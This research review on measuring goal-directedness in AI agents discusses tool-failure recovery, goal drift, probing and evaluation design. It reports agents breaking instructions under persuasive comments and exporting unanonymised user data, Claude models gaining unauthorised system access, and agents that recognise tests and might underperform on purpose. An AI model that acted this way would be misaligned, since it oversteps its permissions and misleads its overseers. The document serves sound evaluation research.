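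This distinguishes following the current instructions from continuing past behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the models that continued had missed the change or had noticed it and ignored it.

In a third test, the system prompt asked for profit and the user message that followed asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had obeyed the rewritten system prompt in the earlier test. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the GPT models in following the system prompt, yet it was among the quickest to inherit another agent's drift. A single trait such as "commitment to the assigned goal" therefore doesn't describe these models well.

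The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. When the newer models took over a queue that GPT-4o mini had sorted under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned order. Any preference of their own for treating the sickest first wasn't strong enough to prevent this. But sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, so the models may have returned to the assigned goal more often only because the queue was easier to fix.

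### Reversing which value the agent has to protect

An agent that gives in to pressure may be easily swayed, or it may already favour what it is being pushed towards. To tell these explanations apart, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, ran each conflict in both directions. One pair of experiments set efficiency against security. In the first, the instructions favoured efficiency and comments in the code argued for security. The second swapped the two values. Each direction also had runs without these comments. An easily swayed agent should give in in both directions, while an agent that leans towards security should give in only when the comments argue for it.

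Each run consisted of 12 programming tasks. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favour efficiency but read comments in favour of security, it broke its instructions more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It drifted little when the two values were swapped. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke instructions to favour usefulness when they read comments in favour of privacy, but hardly ever the other way round. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, exporting user records without anonymising them.

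The scoring can count a mistake as a preference. In the convenience-versus-security test, the agent was told to write passwords directly into the code, and a program counted their absence as a violation. Some agents left the passwords out even when the code had no comments opposing the practice. A language-model judge that looked for deliberate violations didn't confirm these cases, and the researchers suggest that the agents may have been unable to follow the instruction.

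Testing arguments in both directions controls for how easily an agent gives in, but only if the arguments are equally strong. One comment in favour of privacy is a mandatory compliance notice that mentions auditors and major fines. It is hard to write an equally forceful case for convenience. An agent may also have believed that such a notice came from someone entitled to overrule its instructions, in which case it was following what it took to be its new assigned goal. To separate a leaning towards privacy from deference to authority, an experimenter could attribute the same argument to the legal department in some runs and to an anonymous stranger in others.

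## Telling inability and false belief from lack of pursuit

Suppose the tool that changes reservations is permanently down, but the airline agent could still get the customer onto the Thursday flight by cancelling the old booking and making a new one. Instead, it tells the customer that the change isn't possible. The agent may be unable to plan or carry out this workaround. It may believe something false, such as that cancelling would forfeit the customer's fare. Or it may not be pursuing the Thursday flight at all, but some other goal that refusing serves.

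The message and the database look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can measure the agent's abilities separately, change its instructions while keeping the task fixed, or examine the model's internal activity.

### Measuring ability on its own

Everitt and colleagues, who define goal-directedness by effort, turn their definition into a ratio:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

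Each score is an average over many runs. The random score comes from choosing actions at random, and the full-use score is what the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. A GD of 1 means the agent fully used its abilities, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance. A GD above 1 means the experimenter underestimated the agent's abilities.

Nobody can observe the full-use score directly, so the researchers split a task into subtasks, test the agent on each one separately, and simulate an agent that does as well on each subtask within the whole task as the real agent did in the separate tests.

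In one task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings have noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors from that test to the true heights, picks the two blocks that look tallest with those errors, and records the height of the resulting tower.

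Suppose, with invented numbers, that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.5 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm. The model's GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.6. A model that measures less accurately, so that its simulated towers average only 16.5 cm, would score 1 for building the same towers.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to measure five blocks and build two towers of roughly equal height. It measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It then went ahead without them and built a suboptimal tower. Neither inability nor a false belief explains this well, since the model had written down both the problem and the remedy.

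In another task, the model knew the heights and had to plan and build two towers of similar height, while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia text to 20% of the status updates. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high GD scores because they built about as well here as in a separate building test. GPT-4o was almost perfect in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task, so its GD was lower, a difference that success rates alone would not have shown.

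The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that required measuring. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. The order was also similar when a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up, except among the Gemini models.

Models often do worse in long conversations, which could also explain the shortfall. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length isn't the whole explanation. But the experimenters decided what the model should do next, and organising a job with several parts is arguably an ability too, which some models may lack. The logs are some evidence against this, since the models nearly always had the right idea of how the parts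 fitted together.

### A ratio for recovery

The same method could apply to the airline agent, with recovery skills as the subtasks. Suppose that in separate tests it notices a failed change 95% of the time, finds the cancel-and-rebook route 80% of the time when told that the tool is gone, and carries out that route 90% of the time when told to. If these skills are independent, an agent using all of them would recover in 68.4% of runs (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). Suppose the agent actually recovers in 45% of runs, and the harness would fix the booking in 5% of runs with the model idle. The idle rate replaces the random score, so the ratio is (45 − 5)/(68.4 − 5), or 0.63.

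The skills probably aren't independent, because a complicated reservation makes all of them harder. In the extreme case, the agent succeeds at all three skills on the same half of the reservations and fails at all three on the other half. Multiplying the average success rates then gives 12.5%, although the agent can recover in 50% of cases. The experimenter should therefore estimate the skills for each reservation separately, multiply those estimates, and then average the products.

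Testing whether the agent notices a failure is also difficult, because asking "did the change go through?" suggests that it may not have. Asking for the customer's current flight, among other routine questions, would hint at the failure less.

### When the correction hides a lack of pursuit

A serious objection to this method is that a subtask measures willingness as well as ability. A model that measures carelessly in the full task may do the same in the separate test. In the invented block example, suppose the model could build 17.5 cm towers but measures each block only once in both settings. The simulated and actual towers both average 16.5 cm, so the correction counts a lack of pursuit as a lack of ability and gives a GD of 1 when it should be 0.6.

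Everitt and colleagues reply that small subtasks plausibly require less goal-directedness than long ones. Otherwise, they argue, models would appear fully goal-directed, or the length of the conversation would explain any shortfall, and neither is the case. This shows that correcting for ability doesn't hide all of an agent's lack of goal-directedness, but not how much it hides. Underestimating an agent's ability makes its score too high, so a low score such as 0.6 still suggests unused ability, while a score of 1 could come from an agent that is equally careless on subtasks and full tasks.

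The experimenter can reduce the problem by using different prompts and repeated attempts to get better work out of the agent in the subtasks. The best performance anyone obtains is a lower limit on what the agent can do.

A low score doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

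### Warning the agent that tools fail

Changing the prompt can reveal ability that the agent doesn't normally use. Zhu and colleagues ran their ToolMaze tasks with the standard prompt and again with one warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The table gives the share of tasks completed with each prompt.

| Model | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
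|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.3% → 48.8% | 18.8% → 24.0% | 3.3% → 9.5% | 2.3% → 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.5% → 44.3% | 22.8% → 25.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |

When the first reply from a tool was silently wrong, Gemini completed 27 of 400 tasks without the warning and 173 with it. The warning didn't change the model itself, so inability can't explain most of the difference, though a few tasks may have changed by chance. Inability could explain the 227 tasks that Gemini still failed, and most of MiniMax's failures on silent errors, which the warning hardly affected.

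Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models lack awareness of anomalies and that explicit prompting only partly corrects this. But besides a warning, the new prompt contained instructions to check that returned values were reasonable, a note that different combinations of tools might do the same job, and instructions to stop and report the reason if no available approach could complete a step. These additions address different possible causes of failure.

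Missing information probably doesn't explain Claude's failures to recover from the explicit temporary errors. A message such as "too many requests" appeared in both versions, so Claude could see that the call had failed and that the problem might pass. It could evidently retry, but often didn't recover without the extra instructions. This is unused ability, but not necessarily a lack of pursuit. The standard prompt didn't specify when an agent should keep trying, whereas the new one allowed it to stop only when nothing else would work. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer assigned goal.

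Information matters more for the silent errors. Suppose an agent assumes that one tool reply in 1,000 is wrong, then sees a value that is 50 times as likely in a wrong reply as in a right one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this reply is wrong is only about 5%, so carrying on is reasonable. If a warning raises the assumed rate to one in 20, the same value makes an error about 72% likely, and the agent should check, even though its goal hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and many of ToolMaze's false replies were much more blatant, so failing to examine replies probably also accounts for some of the errors.

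For permanent faults, some of the gain may have come from the new prompt allowing the agent to stop, which was correct in the quarter of tasks that had no alternative route.

To separate these effects, an experimenter could test each addition in its own set of runs. One prompt would say only that tools sometimes return wrong data, another only when to stop, and a third would only urge the agent to try hard. If the first raised the return rate and the third had no effect, a false belief about the tools would be the better explanation. The clean runs should use every prompt too, to show whether a warning makes agents distrust good data. ToolMaze's clean scores differ by at most 3.5 points between the two conditions, but Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in the runs with faults, so this comparison may not test for false alarms.

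Everitt and colleagues tried a prompt of the last kind on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Neither sentence contained anything about blocks or measuring, so the change is hard to attribute to ability or to beliefs about the blocks. But the encouragement didn't raise the model to its full-use score. And an agent that takes less care after being told that its answer doesn't matter could simply believe what it was told.

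### Decoding the agent's map

If an agent fails because it believes something false, its actions should make sense given that belief. Arghal and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, which they had told to walk to a goal square on a grid. They tried to read the model's picture of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that takes some of the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They ran the probe on every square to produce a decoded map. They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and checked whether the model's mistakes were among them. For example, if the goal is to the left but the decoded map shows it to the right, a step to the right is wrong on the real grid but correct on the map.

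Averaged over five grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls, but only 37.4% on the most maze-like grids, where the model made most mistakes.

The decoded maps are blurry because the probe labelled squares near the goal as the goal too. It usually labelled the true square correctly, with a recall of 83% to 99%, but its precision was low. For the main comparison, the researchers kept only the most likely square for the goal and for the agent. These squares were on average less than two steps from the true positions, even on the largest grids, but an error of that size can change the best move.

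They also accepted any move that was optimal for at least one of up to ten candidate goal positions. More of the model's moves passed this test than were optimal on the real grid. This is weak support for the map, because with a longer list of possible goals, almost any move is optimal for one of them.

A mistaken move can also match a blurry decoded map by chance. If the map always has one best move, and that move always differs from the best move on the real grid, then a move chosen at random from the three wrong ones would match the map a third of the time. The 57.9% should therefore be compared with the match rate for randomly chosen wrong moves.

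A reverse check gives less support to the false-belief explanation. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid somewhat more often than the decoded map. The probe may therefore be missing information that the model uses. The probe decoded the map before the model began its written reasoning, and the model could still consult the grid in the prompt after that.

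Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once did. In 144 control cases where the correct move was the same in both runs, patching left the move unchanged, so it didn't simply disrupt the model.

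This leaves the cause open. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is much like giving the model a different grid, so it would change the move whether or not the model used the map that the probe found. Single-layer patches at the places where the probe read the map had no effect.

### When a correct belief doesn't guide the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, continued this work with the same model on a grid with a key and a door. They estimated what the model believed about its position and how much it valued each square, and measured how much value it lost by not taking the best move given that belief. This loss, which they call the belief-action gap, fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the model's location became harder to decode.

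The size of the gap depends on how well the researchers estimated the values, which they inferred from the model's own moves. Their estimates predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap could therefore come from errors in the estimates.

Asking the model directly provides simpler evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The researchers also tracked its preferred move as it reasoned. In 66 of 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six of its reports about the grid stayed correct. The model gave these reports in answer to separate questions, so it may not have used the same information when it chose a move.

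Walking into a wall doesn't fit any of the three explanations neatly. The model can avoid walls, it reports this one correctly, and hitting it serves no obvious rival goal. The model seems to have failed to use information it could report. An airline agent might have the same problem if it tells the customer "Thursday" but, when asked separately, correctly answers that the booking is for Tuesday. The correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent was indifferent to the flight.

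Okcu and colleagues edited the model's written reasoning by adding a sentence asserting that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70% confident in its first choice, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. Editing the model's activations had little effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Activations at the same place had predicted quite well how decided the model was, which shows that information can be readable from a model without giving a way to control it.

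### Editing an internal goal

Researchers have redirected other models more successfully. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. Eleven groups of the network's activations tracked the cheese's position. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze.

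Copying all eleven groups from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Copying gave only partial control over the agent, and moving the real cheese worked better.

This edit arguably changes a belief rather than a goal. An agent that wants cheese but is wrong about where the cheese is would also walk to the wrong place. The result still helps explain failures, because it identifies activations that carry the target's position and affect where the network goes.

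An edit can also change what an agent does without giving it a new goal. In *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, researchers replaced a robot policy's internal representation of the near future with one from a run that had a different target. The joint commands changed, but they favoured the other target by only 0.56 mm, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 1.299 mm. The interval includes zero, so the edit may not have changed the goal.

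In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing a goal. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, a list of subtasks to write in order, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. To find which attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, carried the next subtask, they copied heads' outputs from a C++ task into a Python task, or the reverse. They selected the heads that made the model begin the copied operation in the other language. Because the code differs between the languages, these heads had to carry the operation itself, not just the next few words.

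In the main experiment, two prompts shared their first two subtasks and differed in the third. The researchers stopped the model just before it wrote the third, made 250 of these heads read the task list from the other prompt, and multiplied the strength of the substituted signal by four. The model then wrote the other prompt's subtask about 94% of the time, even in a different programming language. In a Python-only test, the rate was 77% without the fourfold boost and 97% with it.

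The edit here changed behaviour in the predicted direction, which patching single layers never did in the grid world. But the researchers changed the model's reading of its instructions, so the experiment shows how an assigned goal reaches the model's actions. It doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own that could differ from the assigned one.

Inactivity in these heads would not prove that a model had dropped its goal either. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 most important heads from attending to the task, the model still completed most subtasks, apparently because other heads took over. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads.

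The researchers also examined two kinds of persistence. The model's representation of a subtask lasted while it wrote the code for that subtask, because it kept rereading the task list. But when the researchers forced the code to begin in a misleading way, models of this size did not reliably return to the subtask. A model that fails to return may therefore have represented the right subtask just before the disturbance, and might have acted on that representation if undisturbed.

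## What a return rate can and cannot show about an agent's goals

A return rate measures how often an agent came back after a disturbance. To use it as evidence about goals, an experimenter has to ask which other kinds of agent would have come back just as often. A disturbance can rule out some of these alternatives.

### What a disturbance rules out

In an early example, many researchers tested learning programs on video games for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of random numbers. In the original test software, the Arcade Learning Environment, a game always started in the same state, and the same button presses always had the same result. A program could therefore reach a high score by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen.

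*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrated this with a program named the Brute. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which meant that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns which action is best given what is on the screen.

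| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the normal versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN. With sticky actions, it scored a tenth as much as DQN in Asterix and about a fifth as much in Space Invaders. Both programs had trained with sticky actions, so the Brute had a chance to adapt, but it relies on exactly the same situations recurring. The research software described in *Dopamine* (2018) has sticky actions on by default.

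Machado and colleagues also considered starting each game from a random position. Programs like the Brute still do well then, because the game remains deterministic after it starts. The disturbance had to come during the run to expose a memorised sequence of actions.

DQN's scores show that its actions depend on what happens in the game, but not that it is pursuing points. A long enough list of reflexes, such as "move left when a missile is overhead", could also score well under sticky actions.

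### Returning without a goal

The retry rule is a reflex of this kind. Given enough attempts, a program that resends every failed call will get past any transient fault without keeping track of flights or customers. Its return rate depends largely on the experimenter's settings. If each retry has a 50% chance of working, as in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a program allowed three retries returns in 87.5% of runs. Like the overtrained rats, it would return just as often if the outcome had lost its value.

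Developers can also train more elaborate recoveries. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took recorded runs of tool-using agents, cut them off where a tool failed, and had GPT-5 write continuations in which the agent recovered. They trained four open models on more than 50,000 of the resulting trajectories, giving extra weight to the recovery steps. When a tool fails during a run, their system also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and carries out the repair listed for it, such as retrying, rewriting the request, switching tools or stopping.

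Google's Gemma-3-12B recovered from 23.75% of failures before this treatment and 89.68% after it (the abstract also gives the second figure as 89.86%). Without the stored failures, the trained model recovered from 61.4%. About 28 points of the gain therefore came from the stored failures, which serve as a table matching errors to repairs and so amount to a retry rule with more entries.

Training on successful runs alone raised the share of tasks that Gemma completed from 23.6% to 57.4%, but raised its recovery rate only from 23.8% to 32.8%. Recovery seems to be a partly separate skill from completing tasks. The recovery rate also seems to be a poor measure of commitment, because by that measure the full treatment made Gemma nearly four times as committed to the same requests.

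GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the skill carries over to errors that are not on the stored list, which would be harder to explain as a lookup. But their recovery rates for those errors match their main benchmark rates to one decimal place for all four models, so it is hard to tell how well the skill carries over.

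### How strongly returns favour a planner

Suppose a planner is an agent that works out which actions would bring about an outcome and then takes them. With invented rates, a planner and a retry rule might return this often:

| Disturbance | Planner | Retry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 80% | 80% |
| Tool removed | 70% | 10% |

Timeouts can't separate the two, however many the experimenter runs, because every result is equally likely from both. Now suppose the experimenter removes the reservation tool in ten runs and the agent returns in seven. Each return multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by 7 (0.7/0.1), and each failure divides them by 3 (0.9/0.3):

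7⁷ / 3³ ≈ 30,500

The result favours the planner by about 30,000 to 1. Someone who beforehand thought the retry rule was a thousand times more likely than the planner would now favour the planner by about 30 to 1.

This calculation treats the ten runs as independent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the rule contains a substitute tool for one task in seven, and returns 70% of the time on those tasks and never on the others. Its average return rate is still 10%. If the ten runs cover ten different tasks, the odds are 30,000 to 1 as before. If they are ten repeats of a single task, the rule has a one-in-seven chance of containing a substitute for that task, and if it does, it is as likely as the planner to return in seven of the ten runs. The odds are then only 7 to 1. An experimenter would therefore learn far more from removing twenty different tools than from removing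 the same tool 200 times.

The calculation also considers only two kinds of agent. A model with PALADIN-style training might return 65% of the time after losing a tool, by applying learned substitutions instead of working them out afresh. Seven returns in ten favour the planner over that model by only about 1.06 to 1, which barely distinguishes the two.

The experimenter can measure the retry rule's return rate by writing a script that follows the rule and running it in the same environment. The planner's rate depends on how capable the agent is, so estimating it requires separate tests of ability.

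### Which goal the planner has

Suppose the evidence shows that the airline agent is a planner. It could be planning to finish the task, to do whatever the user asks, or to get a good mark from whatever grades the run. When the reservation tool disappears, cancelling the booking and making a new one serves all three goals. If an agent with any of these goals would return 70% of the time, seven returns in ten runs don't change the odds between the goals, even though those runs gave 30,000 to 1 against the retry rule.

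An agent told to persist, as Kraishan's was, might also return because its goal is to obey that instruction. Telling such goals apart requires a disturbance that makes them lead to different actions, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott and colleagues turned their idea of goal-directedness as predictability into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To calculate it:

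1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.
2. For every level of success an agent could have at that goal, find the policy that reaches this level while otherwise being as random as possible.
3. Pick the policy from this set that best predicts the agent's actual choices.
4. Measure how much better it predicts them than guessing does.

For a single decision, the last step is:

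MEG = average of ln p − ln(1/n)

Here p is the probability the chosen policy gave to the agent's action, and n is the number of available actions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and the cheese is on one side. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, p is 1 and MEG is −ln(1/2), or 0.69. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average of ln p is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and MEG is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's pattern of choices is to be an accident.

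The score depends on which situations the experimenter observes. On ordinary runs, the airline script does everything an agent pursuing the booking would do, so it can score just as high. When the experimenter removes a tool, such an agent would take a new route, but the script doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that fit only the usual conditions, but leave this to future work.

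The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter tracks. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. Measuring the airline agent's goal-directedness towards its own tool calls would therefore be pointless. If the experimenter doesn't track the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

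One of their theorems applies to the airline agent if its grader looks only at the final database, so that the agent can affect its mark only through what the database contains. The theorem implies that the agent will then appear at least as goal-directed towards the contents of the database as towards the mark. An agent whose only goal is a good mark would therefore look like one whose goal is the booking, unless the experimenter gives it another way to influence the mark.

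A broad goal can also look like a narrow one. When the researchers widened the target in a small grid world from one square to four, the best possible policy scored lower for the true target, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares, and a goal covering only those squares predicted its moves better than the true target did. Similarly, an airline agent that always books the first suitable flight may seem to want that particular flight.

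The researchers have tried MEG only on a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that it may be impractical to compute in larger settings. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a definition that they consider easier to compute. The definition is based on whether a policy is close to the best one for many different sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few states. They too tested it in toy environments.

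### Choosing environments to identify a goal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much an observer can learn about an agent's rewards by designing its surroundings. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever that adds no extra steps. An observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it also values y. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

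Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed set of states needs few experiments to find an agent's reward for every state, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates each time, and finds the worst state the same way. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. One experiment can test many states at once, so measuring 1,000 states to a precision of 1% would take fewer than 30 experiments.

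The airline agent might face an equivalent choice between closing the case for certain and leaving it open for a 60% chance of getting the customer to the meeting. An agent that values only closed cases would never take the gamble.

The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its reward and that the reward stays the same in every environment. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. For instance, an airline agent that turned down the gamble because it misjudged the odds would seem to care less about the meeting than it does.

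No experiment can rule out the possibility that an agent values all states equally. Such an agent has no goal and no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behavior is consistent with it. Amin and Singh set this case aside by assuming that the agent's reward isn't constant, which is sensible for their purpose. Making that assumption about the airline agent would beg the question, because the retry-rule objection is that the agent may not be pursuing anything at all.

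### What stays open when the goal is known

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do. The result covers an agent that chooses the best action given its beliefs, and whose beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in its original environment.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It wants patients to get better and knows exactly how often each treatment works and which blood pressure goes with which result. A hospital then uses it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the system has observed, but they give different predictions for these patients:

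| What the system believes | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second causal model | 80% | 40% |

A system will choose B if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second. Nothing in its earlier behaviour shows which it believes.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out some choices. The observer is more likely to manage this when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. They prove that an observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any choice. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities, which is another reason to vary the disturbances.

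The problem gets worse if the agent may be pursuing something other than the outcome the observer measures. Past behaviour then supports no prediction about new settings unless the observer assumes something about how the two are related. In the medical example, the researchers assume that the agent's own goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where the measured result is good. This assumption narrows the agent's possible preferences, but not enough to exclude either treatment.

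### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they support this with several problem cases. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero when an agent can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour then scores zero, so the score doesn't show that the mouse isn't after cheese. They are right, and the same holds when a fault leaves the airline agent no way to move the flight. It makes more sense to measure effort in such cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that correcting for ability could in theory handle them.

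In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so we can't infer the mouse's goals from where it ends up. Similarly, if the harness repairs a dropped connection by itself, the recovery isn't evidence of the model's goals. Researchers therefore need runs with the model idle to check whether the connection recovers without it.

An agent's goals are harder to infer when its behavior depends on what it expects other agents to do. If two mice compete for the cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, the first has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer has to model each mouse's beliefs about the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. The same difficulty arises when an airline agent guesses what its customer or grader will do. An experimenter can avoid some of this difficulty by giving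 the customer a fixed script, but that makes the experiment less realistic.

Rajcic and Søgaard are no more optimistic about finding goals by looking inside the model. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against decoding goals from a language model, because researchers who do that usually read the model's activations during a task, not its raw weights.

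They do consider the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if they don't capture an objective property, and are open to it, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. A perturbation experiment needs little more than this. The hypothesis that the airline agent is trying to get the Thursday booking predicts what it will do when a tool disappears, and the prediction can be wrong, whether or not there is a further fact about what the agent really wants. Their objection that goals have no fixed level of generality is never fully resolved, but an experimenter only has to distinguish versions of a goal that would lead to different actions in settings that matter.

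### When stopping is the better sign

Sometimes a good agent shouldn't return. If the reservation tool is gone and the airline's policy forbids cancelling and rebooking, the agent should tell the customer that it can't change the flight. Kraishan's measure would count this as a failure to recover, because the booking doesn't match the one in the clean run. ToolMaze and PALADIN allow stopping as a correct response.

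A justified stop can also be evidence about goals. Suppose, using invented rates, that when every permitted route is closed, an agent whose goal is to serve the customer admits failure 80% of the time, while an agent whose goal is a good mark does so only 20% of the time and otherwise claims success. One honest admission then multiplies the odds of the first kind of agent over the second by four. But an agent that gives up at the first obstacle would also admit failure. The experimenter therefore needs matching runs in which a permitted route is open, because stopping is stronger evidence about goals if the agent takes such a route when it can.

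Returning, on the other hand, can be a bad sign. An error message may report a malfunction, or it may be a legitimate refusal, such as "this change needs a supervisor's approval". Suppose two agents each face 100 malfunctions and 100 refusals:

| Agent | Returns after malfunctions | Returns after refusals | Overall return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 10 | 45% |
| Reckless | 80 | 75 | 77.5% |

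The overall rate makes the reckless agent look far better, although the two are equally good at getting past malfunctions. Both agents may want the Thursday booking equally. They differ in what else they care about, which a score based only on progress towards the booking doesn't measure. This matters in practice. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among the causes.

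To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to make clear to the agent which obstacles are refusals. "Access denied" could mean that the agent lacks permission or that someone has misconfigured the server, and an agent that looks for another way in may have assumed a misconfiguration.

### Agents that recognise a test

Injected faults can look artificial. For example, a tool that worked a minute ago might report that someone has permanently removed it, in the same words each time. An agent that suspects a test and wants to appear reliable has a reason to return, whatever it would do elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals might deliberately fail an evaluation if that served those goals. Either a high or a low return rate could therefore reflect how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

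Repeating the test doesn't show whether the agent pursues the booking in general or only when someone is testing it, because both hypotheses predict the same result in every run that the agent recognises as a test. To distinguish them, an experimenter could copy faults from real service logs in half the runs and tell the agent it is being evaluated in the other half. If the return rates differ, the agent's belief about being tested probably affects its behaviour. If they are the same, either the belief has no effect or the agent recognised both versions as tests.

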